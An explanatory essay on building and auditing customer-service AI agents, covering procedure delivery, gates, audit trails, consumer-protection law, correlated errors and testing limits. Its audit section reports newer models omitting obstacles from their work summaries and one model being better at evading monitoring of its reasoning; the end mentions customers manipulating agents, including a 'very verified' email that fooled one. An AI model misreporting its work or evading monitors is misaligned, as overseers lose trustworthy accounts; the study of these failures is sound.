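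A conversation scores zero if the agent misses a tool call, makes an extra one or makes the calls in the wrong order. Otherwise, its score is the share of details the agent filled in correctly. GPT-4o averaged 0.564 with the whole procedure and 0.717 with the parts. GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.437 to 0.649, so the smaller model with the parts did better than the larger one with the whole procedure.

| GPT-4o's score when | Whole procedure | One part at a time |
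|---|---|---|
| Everything worked | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool failed | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer lacked information | 0.309 | 0.530 |

When everything worked, GPT-4o did no better with the procedure given one part at a time than with the whole procedure. Getting it in parts helped only by making GPT-4o stop when it should. In one telecoms conversation, the tool for verifying the customer failed. GPT-4o had the whole procedure and still checked for a service outage in her area, though the procedure allowed this only after verification. An agent working one part at a time couldn't do this, because it didn't yet have the outage tool.

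The score measures how closely the agent followed the procedure, not how well it served the customer. The customer might reasonably have expected to hear about an outage without proving who she was, but the test would still have marked the agent wrong for telling her. Balaji and colleagues work for Observe.AI, which sells agents built this way. The models they tested are now old, but hiding tools, as Agent Script also does, works just as well on a newer model.

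*SAGE* (Shi, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 27 models whole procedures for six kinds of customer service, including shop and airline refunds. At each turn, a model had to classify the customer's situation and choose the next action. In the more complex procedures, models often classified the situation correctly and then chose the wrong action. Code could help with this weakness, which the researchers call the "Execution Gap".

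In the kettle shop, an agent making this mistake would correctly record that the box is sealed, the kettle arrived 12 days ago and it cost $140, but then pay the refund without asking a manager. Code choosing the action from those facts wouldn't make that mistake. SAGE's scoring software works this way. Three model judges vote on the correct classification, and the software looks up the action that the procedure requires. The researchers didn't test an agent that used code for that step, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

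Scores in most of the six settings peaked around the fifth turn of a conversation and had dropped markedly by the fifteenth. Models also followed the procedure less well when customers were hostile, but their replies stayed just as polite, so a manager who read only the replies could easily miss the decline.

### A strong model with the whole procedure

One experiment gave clear evidence against an external flow. In *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 handle simulated conversations about travel booking, Zoom support and insurance claims. The model either had the whole procedure in its prompt or received one step at a time from LangGraph, a widely used toolkit for building agents. Each condition had 200 conversations per topic.

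| Subject | Failures with the whole procedure | Failures with the LangGraph flow |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 11.5% | 24% |
| Zoom support | 0.5% | 9% |
| Insurance claims | 5% | 17% |

The whole-prompt approach worked even for the insurance procedure, which had 55 steps. Dennis and colleagues give two main reasons for the difference. In the flow, the model saw only the current step when it wrote a reply, and it lost track of the conversation. The flow also made an extra model call at each branch to decide where to go next. If that call misclassified an insurance claim at the start, the agent asked the wrong questions from then on.

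This second fault doesn't occur when code chooses the branch. The flow in this experiment enforced the order of the steps but relied on a model to read the conversation and choose the branch. In JourneyBench, code chose the branch from tool results, which may be why the two studies had opposite results. But code can't choose alone when the branch depends on what a customer means.

The agents in this experiment also had no tools, so none could pay a refund without permission or skip an identity check. Models played the customers and judged the conversations. A conversation failed if the judge scored it three out of five or lower for completing the procedure. Claude was the main judge of its own conversations. When GPT-4.1 judged them, it still scored the whole procedure higher on task success, accuracy of information and consistency in all three subjects, but the large difference in naturalness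 mostly disappeared.

Here the whole procedure cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as the alternative, because every call included the full text. In Schabert and Peters' experiment it cost less. Evidently, which design costs less depends on how much text the system repeats and how many extra calls it makes.

For a purely conversational task, such as helping someone fix a microphone, these results are a good reason to try the whole procedure first. They provide little evidence about whether to require a check before a payment.

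### Whether weaker models need more help

Schabert and Peters' results suggest that weak models need more structure than strong ones. Yu and colleagues found the opposite. They rewrote bank procedures as a program in readable text, and compared models that saw the whole program with models that saw only the active part. The table shows the share of 125 tasks that each model passed.

| Model | Whole program | Active part only |
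|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.2% | 48.8% |

The two strong models also improved across seven domains combined, mainly because they became better at refusing requests that the rules didn't allow. Another version put the active part first and kept the whole program visible below it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 88.2% of 819 tasks with the ordinary program, 91.0% with this version and 92.9% with the active part alone. More than half of the improvement came from showing the model which part was active, without hiding the rest.

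The weak models probably did worse because the software relied on the model to report when it was entering or leaving each part of the program. The software recorded departures from the procedure but didn't block them. GPT-4o-mini often kept checking after it had finished what the customer asked for. When asked directly where they were in the procedure, even the weak models nearly always answered correctly, but they didn't use that information reliably while working.

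GPT-4o-mini did much better in JourneyBench, where code tracked its place in the procedure and removed the tools it shouldn't use. The tests differ in other ways too, but this suggests that structure helps a small model when software tracks the steps, and hurts when it gives the model more to manage.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, separated showing, telling and enforcing more directly. Their agents carried out simulated projects in which a user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and sometimes mentioned finished work again. A run succeeded only if the agent did every permitted step once and nothing else. In projects with ten steps, Qwen3-235B gave these results:

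| What the agent had | Without extra reasoning | With extra reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist | 55% | 80% |
| A direct instruction each turn | 84% | 88% |
| The instruction and a gate that blocked wrong steps | 98% | 95% |

The checklist's benefit was limited because the model sometimes repeated a step that the list marked as done. Having the model reason through the problem before each reply removed most of the gate's advantage. The gate's high score is also partly due to the test's design, because an agent that simply attempted everything the user mentioned would have succeeded 99% of the time with the gate in place.

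The airline tasks in *τ²-Bench* are a better guide to customer service. On these tasks, a gate that enforced the airline's policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. The gate didn't help a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted the changes that the gate would have blocked. Whether a gate helps may therefore depend more on how often a model breaks the rule than on the model's size.

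Evidence from outside customer service is also mixed. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested supporting software that strong models built for weaker ones. It found that the benefit shrank as the weaker model improved, because the extra structure had fewer errors to correct and could disrupt what already worked. But in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison on general research tasks, the results contradicted the paper's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the software around them. On the harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model in the comparison gained the most. A company therefore can't safely assume that its next model will need less structure.

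A gate can also make answers worse when it has to interpret language. Zhang, Kweon and Han tested one on tasks where the agent had to work out from ordinary text when to act. Qwen3.6-35B scored 63% with the conversation alone and 55% with the gate, which blocked about 22 actions per run, including 17 correct ones. The kettle shop could have the same problem if it let a model's reading of "I only had a quick look" automatically block a refund.

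## Can someone check afterwards what was done?

Suppose the kettle shop refuses a refund in March, and the customer complains in June. A manager, a regulator or a judge who never saw the conversation now has to decide whether the refusal was right. That person needs an audit trail, a record from which an outsider can tell what the agent did and under which rule. It should show:

- the facts the agent used, such as the delivery date
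- the rule it applied, and the version in force that day
- the steps it took, in order
- the action that followed
- who or what authorised that action

Anyone checking a past decision needs to know which version of the rules applied, because rules change. If the shop extended its limit from 30 days to 45 in May, a March refusal on day 38 was correct but could look wrong to someone checking it in June.

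### The agent's own account

The easiest record to get is a summary by the agent. When a case ends, the company's software prompts the model to describe what it did and why, and saves the response. The summary can cover all five points in plain language, but it comes from the model whose conduct is being checked.

Newer models don't always give fuller accounts of their work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. But in two of the tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. At the kettle shop, an agent might similarly fail to look up an order, then write in its summary that the order didn't qualify, without mentioning the failed lookup.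 Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made these omissions much rarer, so a company may be able to reduce the problem through its own prompt.

Some companies also save the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this too is the model's own account. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

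### The log of tool calls

The company's software writes the log of tool calls, so the model can't leave anything out. The log shows that the agent looked up the order at 10:42, got back a delivery date of January 28, and didn't issue a refund.

The log doesn't show why an agent made its decision. One agent might refuse because it miscounted the days, and another because it took "I only had a quick look" to mean that the box was open, but their logs would be identical. The log also omits the rule, unless the company saves the exact policy text that was in the prompt that day.

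Much of what an agent must do for a customer is tell them things, so the company has to keep the conversation too. The transcript shows what the customer could read. Even if the agent has a tool specifically for recording that it gave a warning, the record only proves that the agent called the tool.

### The trace of an encoded procedure

When code applies the rule, it can write down each condition as it checks it. For the refused kettle, the trace might look like this:

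```
rule version:         returns-7, in force from February 1
identity confirmed:   yes, email and postcode match
packaging sealed:     yes, from message 4
days since delivery:  38
limit:                30
result:               refuse
authorised by:        returns-7, no manager involved
```

An auditor can also run version 7 again with the same facts and confirm that it gives the same result. Rerunning a model gives weaker evidence, because it might answer differently the second time, and the provider may have withdrawn that version of the model by June.

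The packaging line records only how a model read the customer's message, so it should point to that message and let a person disagree.

With step-by-step delivery, part of the server's record comes from the model's own reports. The company can check these reports against the log of tool calls, but only for steps that involve a tool.

| What the auditor asks | Agent's own account | Log of tool calls | Trace of an encoded procedure |
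|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts? | Those the agent mentions | Those the tools returned | Those the code compared, including the model's readings |
| Which rule and version? | The rule the agent names | None, unless the company saved the prompt | The branch and its version number |
| Which steps? | Possibly incomplete | Every tool call, in order | Every coded step, in order |
| What action? | The agent's description | The actual request and result | The actual request and result |
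| Who authorised it? | The agent's claim | An approval, if a tool recorded it | The rule or person that opened the gate |

A company can get most of this benefit without encoding the whole procedure. If the model runs the conversation but only code can approve a refund, the code can record the facts and the rule it applied. That record won't show why the model never requested a refund for a customer who deserved one.

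### The same dispute, with and without a notice

Most tests of customer-service agents look only at the result. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) used the full record to test whether agents also followed the process. The main example is a customer who tells a bank about a payment she didn't authorise. Two agents file identical disputes, but only one tells her that she must also confirm the problem in writing, and where to send the confirmation.

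That notice comes from Regulation E, the US rules on electronic payments. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, a bank may require a customer who complains orally to confirm the complaint in writing within 10 business days. If it does, it must tell her about the requirement and where to send the confirmation when she complains.

The omission can cost her money. A bank that can't finish investigating within 10 business days may take up to 45 days, but it normally has to credit the disputed amount to her account in the meantime. It doesn't have to if it required written confirmation and didn't receive it in time. A customer who never heard about the requirement could therefore wait weeks for her money, even though the bank's database shows a correctly filed dispute.

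The benchmark has 120 tasks, 20 in each of six regulated fields. The researchers extracted 53 requirements, mostly from US regulations, and wrote a card for each that links the legal source to the evidence an auditor should find in the record. A model plays the customer. After each run, software checks the final database for the right outcome. Code then checks the order of steps, tool use and whether the submitted details match those the customer confirmed. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judges requirements that depend on language, such as not promising that the customer will win. A run passes on process only if it passes both the code checks and the second model's review.

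Seven models did each task once, for a total of 840 runs. They reached the right outcome in 69.3% of runs, but also followed the right process in only 13.8%. Yu and colleagues call a run with the right outcome and a faulty process a false pass. Four-fifths of the runs that an ordinary test would have counted as successes were false passes.

| Field | Right outcome | Right outcome and process |
|---|---|---|
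| Banking | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| Government benefits | 84.3% | 4.3% |
| Insurance | 80.7% | 17.9% |
| Utilities | 75.7% | 26.4% |
| Telecoms | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| Healthcare | 13.6% | 2.1% |

Models with similar outcome scores can also differ in how often they get the process right. GPT-4o-mini reached the right outcome in 62.5% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 64.2%, but GPT-5.4 also got the process right in 20.8%, compared with 2.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

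False passes are related to ungrounded answers, in which an agent skips the checks that should have produced its answer. But a false pass can also come from a missing notice that didn't affect the outcome. In one insurance task, GPT-5.4-mini drafted a request to review whether a damaged car was beyond repair, and recorded the notices that had to accompany it. The agent then replaced the draft with a corrected one. The customer confirmed the new draft and the software submitted it, but the judge found that the agent hadn't properly carried the notices over. The agent had also never checked whether the person reporting the damage was authorized to do so. A complete log shows both faults, though the insurer's database would contain a valid request.

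### How far to trust the 13.8%

A false pass doesn't necessarily break the law. One coded rule, which came from an institution's workflow rather than a regulation, required the agent to read a summary of the insurance policy before checking the customer's authority. Agents broke this rule in 47 false passes. Removing it would have raised one model's full passes from 18 to 24 tasks. Removing any other single rule changed the total by at most one task for each of the six models other than GPT-4o-mini.

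The judge matters more than any of these rules. In 329 of the 466 false passes, it was the only part of the grader to find a fault. Yu and colleagues compared its verdicts on 120 runs with those of a human expert, and the two agreed 88.3% of the time. The expert rejected 10 of the 33 runs that the judge had passed on process and accepted 4 of the 87 it had failed, so the judge was slightly too lenient overall on those runs. But the researchers had used the same runs to refine the judge, the runs all came from one model, and the expert was a software engineer, not a lawyer. When GPT-6 Astra replaced the judge for six of the seven models, the share of full passes rose only from 13.9% to 14.7%.

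The seven models tested included GPT-5.4, GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but not the newest models, which may well do better. No Claude model was tested, and GPT-6 Astra was used only as a judge. The agents saw the policy but not the full grading checklist, so they may have missed some requirements because nobody had spelled them out. Genesys, which sells customer-service software, helped to fund the work and employs one of the researchers. The 13.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often banks break Regulation E, but much better evidence that a company can't judge an agent's process from its results.

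### What a gate on the last step secures

In the main test, the agent prepared a draft but couldn't submit it. The customer checked the details, and software then submitted the draft only if they still matched what she had confirmed. To see whether this helped, Yu and colleagues compared it with a setup in which GPT-5.4 could submit the draft itself and was responsible for getting the customer's confirmation.

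| Who submitted, and how the researchers scored it | Right outcome | Right outcome and process |
|---|---|---|
| Software, with all checks | 64.2% | 20.8% |
| Agent, with all checks | 67.5% | 0.8% |
| Agent, without the rule against submitting | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| Agent, without any checks on submission | 67.5% | 18.3% |

The gate made only a small difference, 20.8% against 18.3%, once the researchers removed every check specific to submission. That is 25 tasks against 22, which could easily be chance. The gap under the original checks was much larger, 20.8% against 0.8%, but those checks included a rule that the agent must never submit anything itself, so an agent could fail for using a tool the researchers had given it. According to the paper, both arrangements used the same recorded runs. This is hard to reconcile with their different outcome rates, so the researchers presumably ran the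 agent separately for each at some point.

The final comparison also leaves out some of the gate's real value. Besides the rule against submitting, the researchers dropped two checks that any customer would want: whether she had confirmed the details before the agent submitted them, and whether the submitted details matched. When software submits the draft, it guarantees both. Some of the rise from 7.5% to 18.3% may therefore come from ignoring real mistakes by the agent, but the researchers don't separate these from the judge's objections to direct submission.

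A gate on the last step ensures that the bank files only what the customer confirmed, but it doesn't make the agent better at the rest of the process. The customer can confirm the right transaction and amount without knowing that the agent owed her a notice, because she has no reason to expect one.

The bank could also put the notice behind a gate. Its software could send a stored text with the address before it shows her the draft, and the trace would record the text and the time. A ban on promises is harder to enforce this way. If the agent has told her that she'll definitely get her money back, blocking the submission won't undo the promise. Software would have to check the message before sending it, which would require interpreting language.

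### When the law requires an explanation

Regulation E also requires a bank that finds no error to send the customer a written explanation and tell her that she can ask for the documents it relied on. The copies must be understandable. Under the CFPB commentary, for example, a bank that relied on magnetic tape must convert the data into readable form, perhaps by printing it and explaining the codes. A raw log of an AI agent's tool calls would probably not meet that standard.

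Banks must keep evidence that they complied with Regulation E for at least two years. According to the CFPB, they can give many of the required notices orally or in writing, so for a chat or phone agent much of that evidence will be in the conversation. Banks must also start investigating promptly after a spoken complaint, without waiting for a written one. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* lists failure to do so as a common violation. A trace with a time on each step would show whether the bank had started promptly.

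US rules on credit refusals, in Regulation B, require more specific reasons. They can apply in an ordinary support chat, such as when a customer asks for a higher credit card limit. If the bank refuses, it must give her the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Citing internal policy or a score that was too low isn't enough. The reasons must also describe the factors the bank actually considered. If code rejected the application because her income was below a set amount, the trace contains the reason. If a model weighed the whole application, the bank can ask it for a reason afterwards, but must then show that the answer describes the decision and isn't just plausible.

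The EU has a similar requirement for decisions made entirely by software. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids such decisions when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

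The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It might be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Simply handing over an algorithm isn't enough. If the company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

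An encoded procedure makes it easier to explain a decision to a customer. The company can rerun the code with only her income changed and tell her that she would have qualified with a higher one. With a model, the company would need many runs to separate the effect of her income from random variation. Even with code, someone still has to put the relevant branch into a sentence she can understand.

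The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and both the supplier and the company using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs have to help people spot risks and monitor the system, but the Act doesn't expressly require them to show which version of a company's rule decided a case. The logging duties were due to apply in August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and until August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The listed uses include assessing people's credit, pricing their life or health insurance and deciding whether they get public benefits.

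### Cases these laws don't reach

None of these rules was written for ordinary retail refunds, such as one for a $64 kettle. Regulation E covers errors in electronic payments, not a shop's decision about a return, and even at a bank it excludes routine questions about a balance. Regulation B covers credit. The AI Act doesn't list refund agents among its high-risk uses, and changing a delivery address or explaining a late parcel is unlikely to affect anyone significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. Refusing a European customer a refund that consumer law guarantees might come closer.

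The shop may still have to defend what its agent told a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. A page on the same website ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within the week, and had to argue with the airline for months.

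In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

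The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it illustrates why records matter. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada didn't tell the Civil Resolution Tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. Its contract defence failed because it didn't supply the terms it relied on. It also gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal inferred that this evidence wouldn't have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight.

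A full trace might have shown Air Canada where its chatbot's answer came from and which other customers had received it. It wouldn't have won the case for the airline, because the answer was misleading. The airline would have been just as responsible if the chatbot had followed an encoded procedure.

### Complete records of bad rules

The main objection to relying on an audit trail is that it doesn't protect customers from a bad rule. If the kettle shop's code counted from the order date, the shop could have a flawless record of every refusal and still owe many of those customers a refund. A detailed record may even make matters worse if a manager takes it as proof that the decision was fair.

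The trace does make the damage easier to repair. Once a customer has shown that the rule is wrong, the shop can search for everyone it refused because of the order date, recalculate what it owes them and pay them. If a model had decided each case from the policy, someone would have to read the conversations to find the customers it had wrongly refused. But the shop can only start the search once somebody notices the fault. It therefore has to give customers a way to challenge the rule itself, and have people review a sample of cases, including those where the agent followed every step.

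A second objection is that nobody can read a procedure with thousands of rules. Trooskens and colleagues found that code generated by a model can be especially hard to follow. This matters less for a single complaint, because the trace shows the few rules that affected that customer. It matters more to someone checking whether the rules as a whole treat people fairly, since two sensible rules can produce an unfair result together. They would have to test the code with invented customers, changing one fact at a time, and would still miss combinations that nobody thought to try.

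The written policy is much easier to read, and a customer or regulator can challenge it directly, but it doesn't show how the agent applied it. The cards in *CXBENCH* are a useful model for connecting a policy to its application, because each one links a requirement to its source and to the evidence that an agent met it. The kettle shop could similarly store the relevant sentence of its policy, the reason for it and the name of the person responsible next to each branch of its code. An auditor who found "order date" in the code would then see "within 30 days of delivery" beside it and know whom to ask about the mismatch.

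## What changes when the same task is repeated a million times

Suppose the kettle shop grows into a large chain, and its agent handles a million refund requests with a 0.5% chance of getting each one wrong. If a mistake in one case doesn't affect the chance of a mistake in another, the chain should expect about 5,000 wrong results (1,000,000 × 0.005). The standard deviation, which measures how far the total is likely to stray from that figure, is √(1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.995), or about 70. There is about a 95% chance that the total will fall between 4,860 and 5,140. If a wrong result costs $40 on average, the chain can set aside $200,000 and be nearly certain that this is within 3% of what the errors will actually cost.

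Now suppose the chain encodes the procedure, and there is a 0.5% chance that its rule is wrong for every case. The expected number of wrong results is still 5,000, but the actual number will be either zero or a million. The standard deviation is about 70,500, a thousand times larger than before, and a million wrong results would cost $40 million. Engineers call this a common-cause error because a single fault makes every case of the same kind go wrong.

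A single rule like this has only a 1 in 200 chance of being wrong, but a company with 200 such independent rules has a 63% chance that at least one is wrong (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

### Why a model's errors cluster

A model's errors are rarely as independent as assumed in the first calculation. If 200 people handled the refunds, they would misunderstand different parts of the policy. A chain that uses one model with one prompt in effect has a single employee handling every refund, so the same misunderstanding can recur across many cases.

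Suppose a customer returns a $64 kettle and a $50 toaster together. The chain's $100 limit on automatic refunds is meant to apply to the total, so the $114 refund needs a manager's approval. If the model compares each item with the limit instead, it will refund both without asking, and it will probably do the same for nearly everyone who makes a similar return. If those customers make up 0.5% of the million, the chain again has about 5,000 errors, but they all come from misreading one clause.

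Even a weak connection between errors makes the total much harder to predict. For *n* cases with an error rate of *p*, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is:

*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *ρ* is the average correlation between errors in any two cases. It is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if all the cases succeed or fail together. With a correlation of only 0.001, the standard deviation of the number of errors in a million refunds rises from 70 to about 2,200. The chain's average error rate hasn't changed, but the chain could easily have 3,000 errors one year and 7,000 the next.

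In a paper on reliability engineering, Pan and colleagues found this kind of clustering in records of self-driving cars. They analysed 479 occasions between late 2017 and late 2019 when test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode. The variance was three times what independent events would produce for Pony AI, about twice for Waymo, and close to the expected level for two other companies. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling, but once the researchers allowed for the extra variation, they could no longer distinguish the fall from chance. A retailer comparing this month's refund errors with last month's could also mistake a cluster of errors for a trend.

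Clustering also limits how many errors a second model can catch. If two agents each miss 0.5% of problems independently, they will both miss the same problem only 25 times in a million. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so a company can't just multiply their error rates. A second copy of the model might read the $100 clause the same way and approve all 5,000 refunds, so a line of code that adds up the prices would be a better check.

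### Which errors come to light first

A million refunds a year is about 2,740 a day. Suppose someone at the chain reviews 20 of each day's refunds, chosen at random. A rule that is wrong for every customer will show up in the first day's sample, after it has affected at most a few thousand people. An error that affects 0.5% of cases has about a 10% chance of showing up in any one day's sample, so the reviewer will need about ten days on average to find the first example.

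That wait is about the same whether the errors are random or come from a misread clause, but the reviewer learns more from an error caused by the clause. Once she has seen the $114 refund, she can search for other returns with two items, confirm the pattern and correct the instruction. A random mistake gives her no pattern to search for, because the agent may handle the same case correctly when she runs it again.

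Reviewing cases works only if the reviewer knows the right answer. Someone who checks refunds against the same mistaken rule will approve them all. Complaints come from outside the company, so they can reveal a mistake that everyone inside it shares. But customers mostly complain about errors that cost them money, and few will report getting $114 without a manager's approval. A rule that is too generous can therefore last much longer than one that is too strict.

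### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Even a rule that is too strict can stay in use despite thousands of complaints. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a largely automated system, later known as Robodebt, to look for welfare overpayments. The software applied a simple rule consistently and used no language model.

Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a total for the year. If the person didn't supply payslips or other details, the system spread the total evenly across the year and treated the average as their actual income for each fortnight.

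A woman might earn $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income while she claims. Dividing $26,000 by 26 fortnights gives $1,000 for each, so the system would record $1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight she claimed and calculate that she had to repay some of her benefits. The average is accurate only for people with steady incomes, and many people claim benefits because their income varies.

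The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages in this way didn't fit the law. From March 2017, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, but kept using the rule for everyone else until November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court. In 2021, that court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from roughly 433,000 people.

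When the same error affects many cases, a successful complaint about one is evidence about the rest. A ruling that one debt was invalid was evidence about every debt calculated in the same way, but the government treated the rulings as decisions about individual people. A retailer would repeat this mistake if it refunded each customer who complained about a wrong date but didn't correct the date in the code.

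Giving the cases to a language model wouldn't necessarily have helped. A model told to average the income would probably have done so. A model that worked from the law might have flagged that it required fortnightly figures, but officials had already received that advice and might have overruled the model.

### What a clean test can prove

Companies try to find errors before launch by testing, but even a perfect result proves less than it seems to. If an agent fails a proportion *p* of cases, its chance of getting through *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

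(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, we would see zero failures in *n* cases less than 5% of the time.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Errors in a million cases at that rate |
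|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The agent's true error rate may be far below the bound, but 500 tests without a failure are not enough to distinguish an agent that will make six errors in a million cases from one that will make 6,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.95% for 500 tests.

The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real cases. Five hundred error-free refunds for single items are no evidence of how the system will handle customers who return two. The bound applies only to the system the company tested, and Pan and colleagues warn that evidence of reliability can become outdated when the model, its documents or its tools change. If a provider replaces the model every few months, a company may never collect 300,000 cases from one version.

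This limit applies only partly to code. The kettle shop's refund program has five possible results, and its only numerical thresholds are 30 days and $100. A programmer can test each branch, along with day 30, day 31 and prices just above and below $100. Because the program is deterministic, a few dozen tests can show how it would behave over millions of runs, though not whether 30 days is the right limit or whether the count should start at delivery. If a model still has to judge whether the box is sealed, the 3/*n* bound applies to that judgment.

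### Utah's prescribing pilot

Regulators in Utah had to decide how many checked cases were enough. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the system chooses only from approved options, using images of the patient's face and structured medical information. It prescribes only products applied to the skin and doesn't treat severe acne.

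Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The system then prescribes on its own, and a physician reviews every case afterwards until the pilot reaches 500 patients. After that, physicians review only a sample. Accounts of the last two stages differ. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to 600. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the later sample as weekly, while ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, reports that the sample is 10% of prescriptions each month.

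If physicians found no dangerous prescriptions among the first 500 patients, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous prescriptions would be 0.6%. With 600 patients it would be 0.5%, the error rate at which the refund chain produced 5,000 wrong results. Only the first 100 patients have their prescriptions checked in advance, and finding no dangerous ones among them could lower the bound only to 3%.

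According to ABC News, the system can move to the next stage only if it agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time, causes no serious adverse events, and gets written approval from the state. The first condition would allow 25 disagreements in 500 cases. Many of those might be harmless, since two good doctors can choose different creams. The second condition is stricter, but we would learn little from the system meeting it, because serious reactions to acne creams should be rare anyway. Showing that they affect fewer than one patient in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients with no serious reactions.

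Nolla also has evidence from before the launch. Its chief medical adviser told KSL that it had tested more than 10,000 cases, and the company reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations. If none of those 10,000 cases had contained a dangerous error, the bound on the rate of such errors would be 0.03%, but we can't tell from either figure how many did.

Once physicians review only a 10% sample, each wrong prescription has a one in ten chance of reaching them. On average, the first one they see will be the tenth, however rare the fault is. If the fault affects one patient in a thousand, the system will have treated about 10,000 people by then. But physicians also review every case that involves a side effect or an escalation, and weekly check-ins send patients who aren't improving to a clinician. This seems a sensible way to begin with a mild skin cream, but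 five hundred cases would be far too few for a drug that could kill the wrong patient.

### Customers who try again

A customer who is refused a refund for an opened kettle can start a new conversation and ask again, but testers usually calculate error rates as if each customer asks only once. If the agent has a 2% chance of wrongly paying each time, and the attempts are independent, her chance of at least one refund is about 18% in ten tries (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and slightly better than even in 35. Her chance in k tries is 1 − pass^k, where pass^k is the chance that the agent gets every attempt right.

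The calculation could be wrong in either direction. If the agent has understood the customer's message correctly and the case is clear, sending the same words again may never work. But she can also reword her message. After a few refusals she will know which facts matter and may stop mentioning that she opened the box, so her tenth attempt could have a much better chance than her first. An error rate measured on ordinary customers doesn't cover someone who is trying to get the agent to make a mistake.

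Retries also help people who deserve a refund. If the agent wrongly refuses 2% of valid requests at random, a customer who asks twice has a 0.04% chance of being refused both times. But this only helps people with the time and confidence to ask again, and a customer who trusts the first answer loses her money.

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time it gets the same facts, so customers gain nothing by retrying with those facts. But any loophole in the rule works for everyone. On the kettle shop's web page, a customer with an opened box can tick "sealed" and get her $64 on the first attempt. If she posts the trick online and 1% of the chain's million customers copy it, the chain loses $640,000. Models can also have loopholes that people can share. The "very verified" email that fooled Salesforce's agent might have worked for anyone who typed it.

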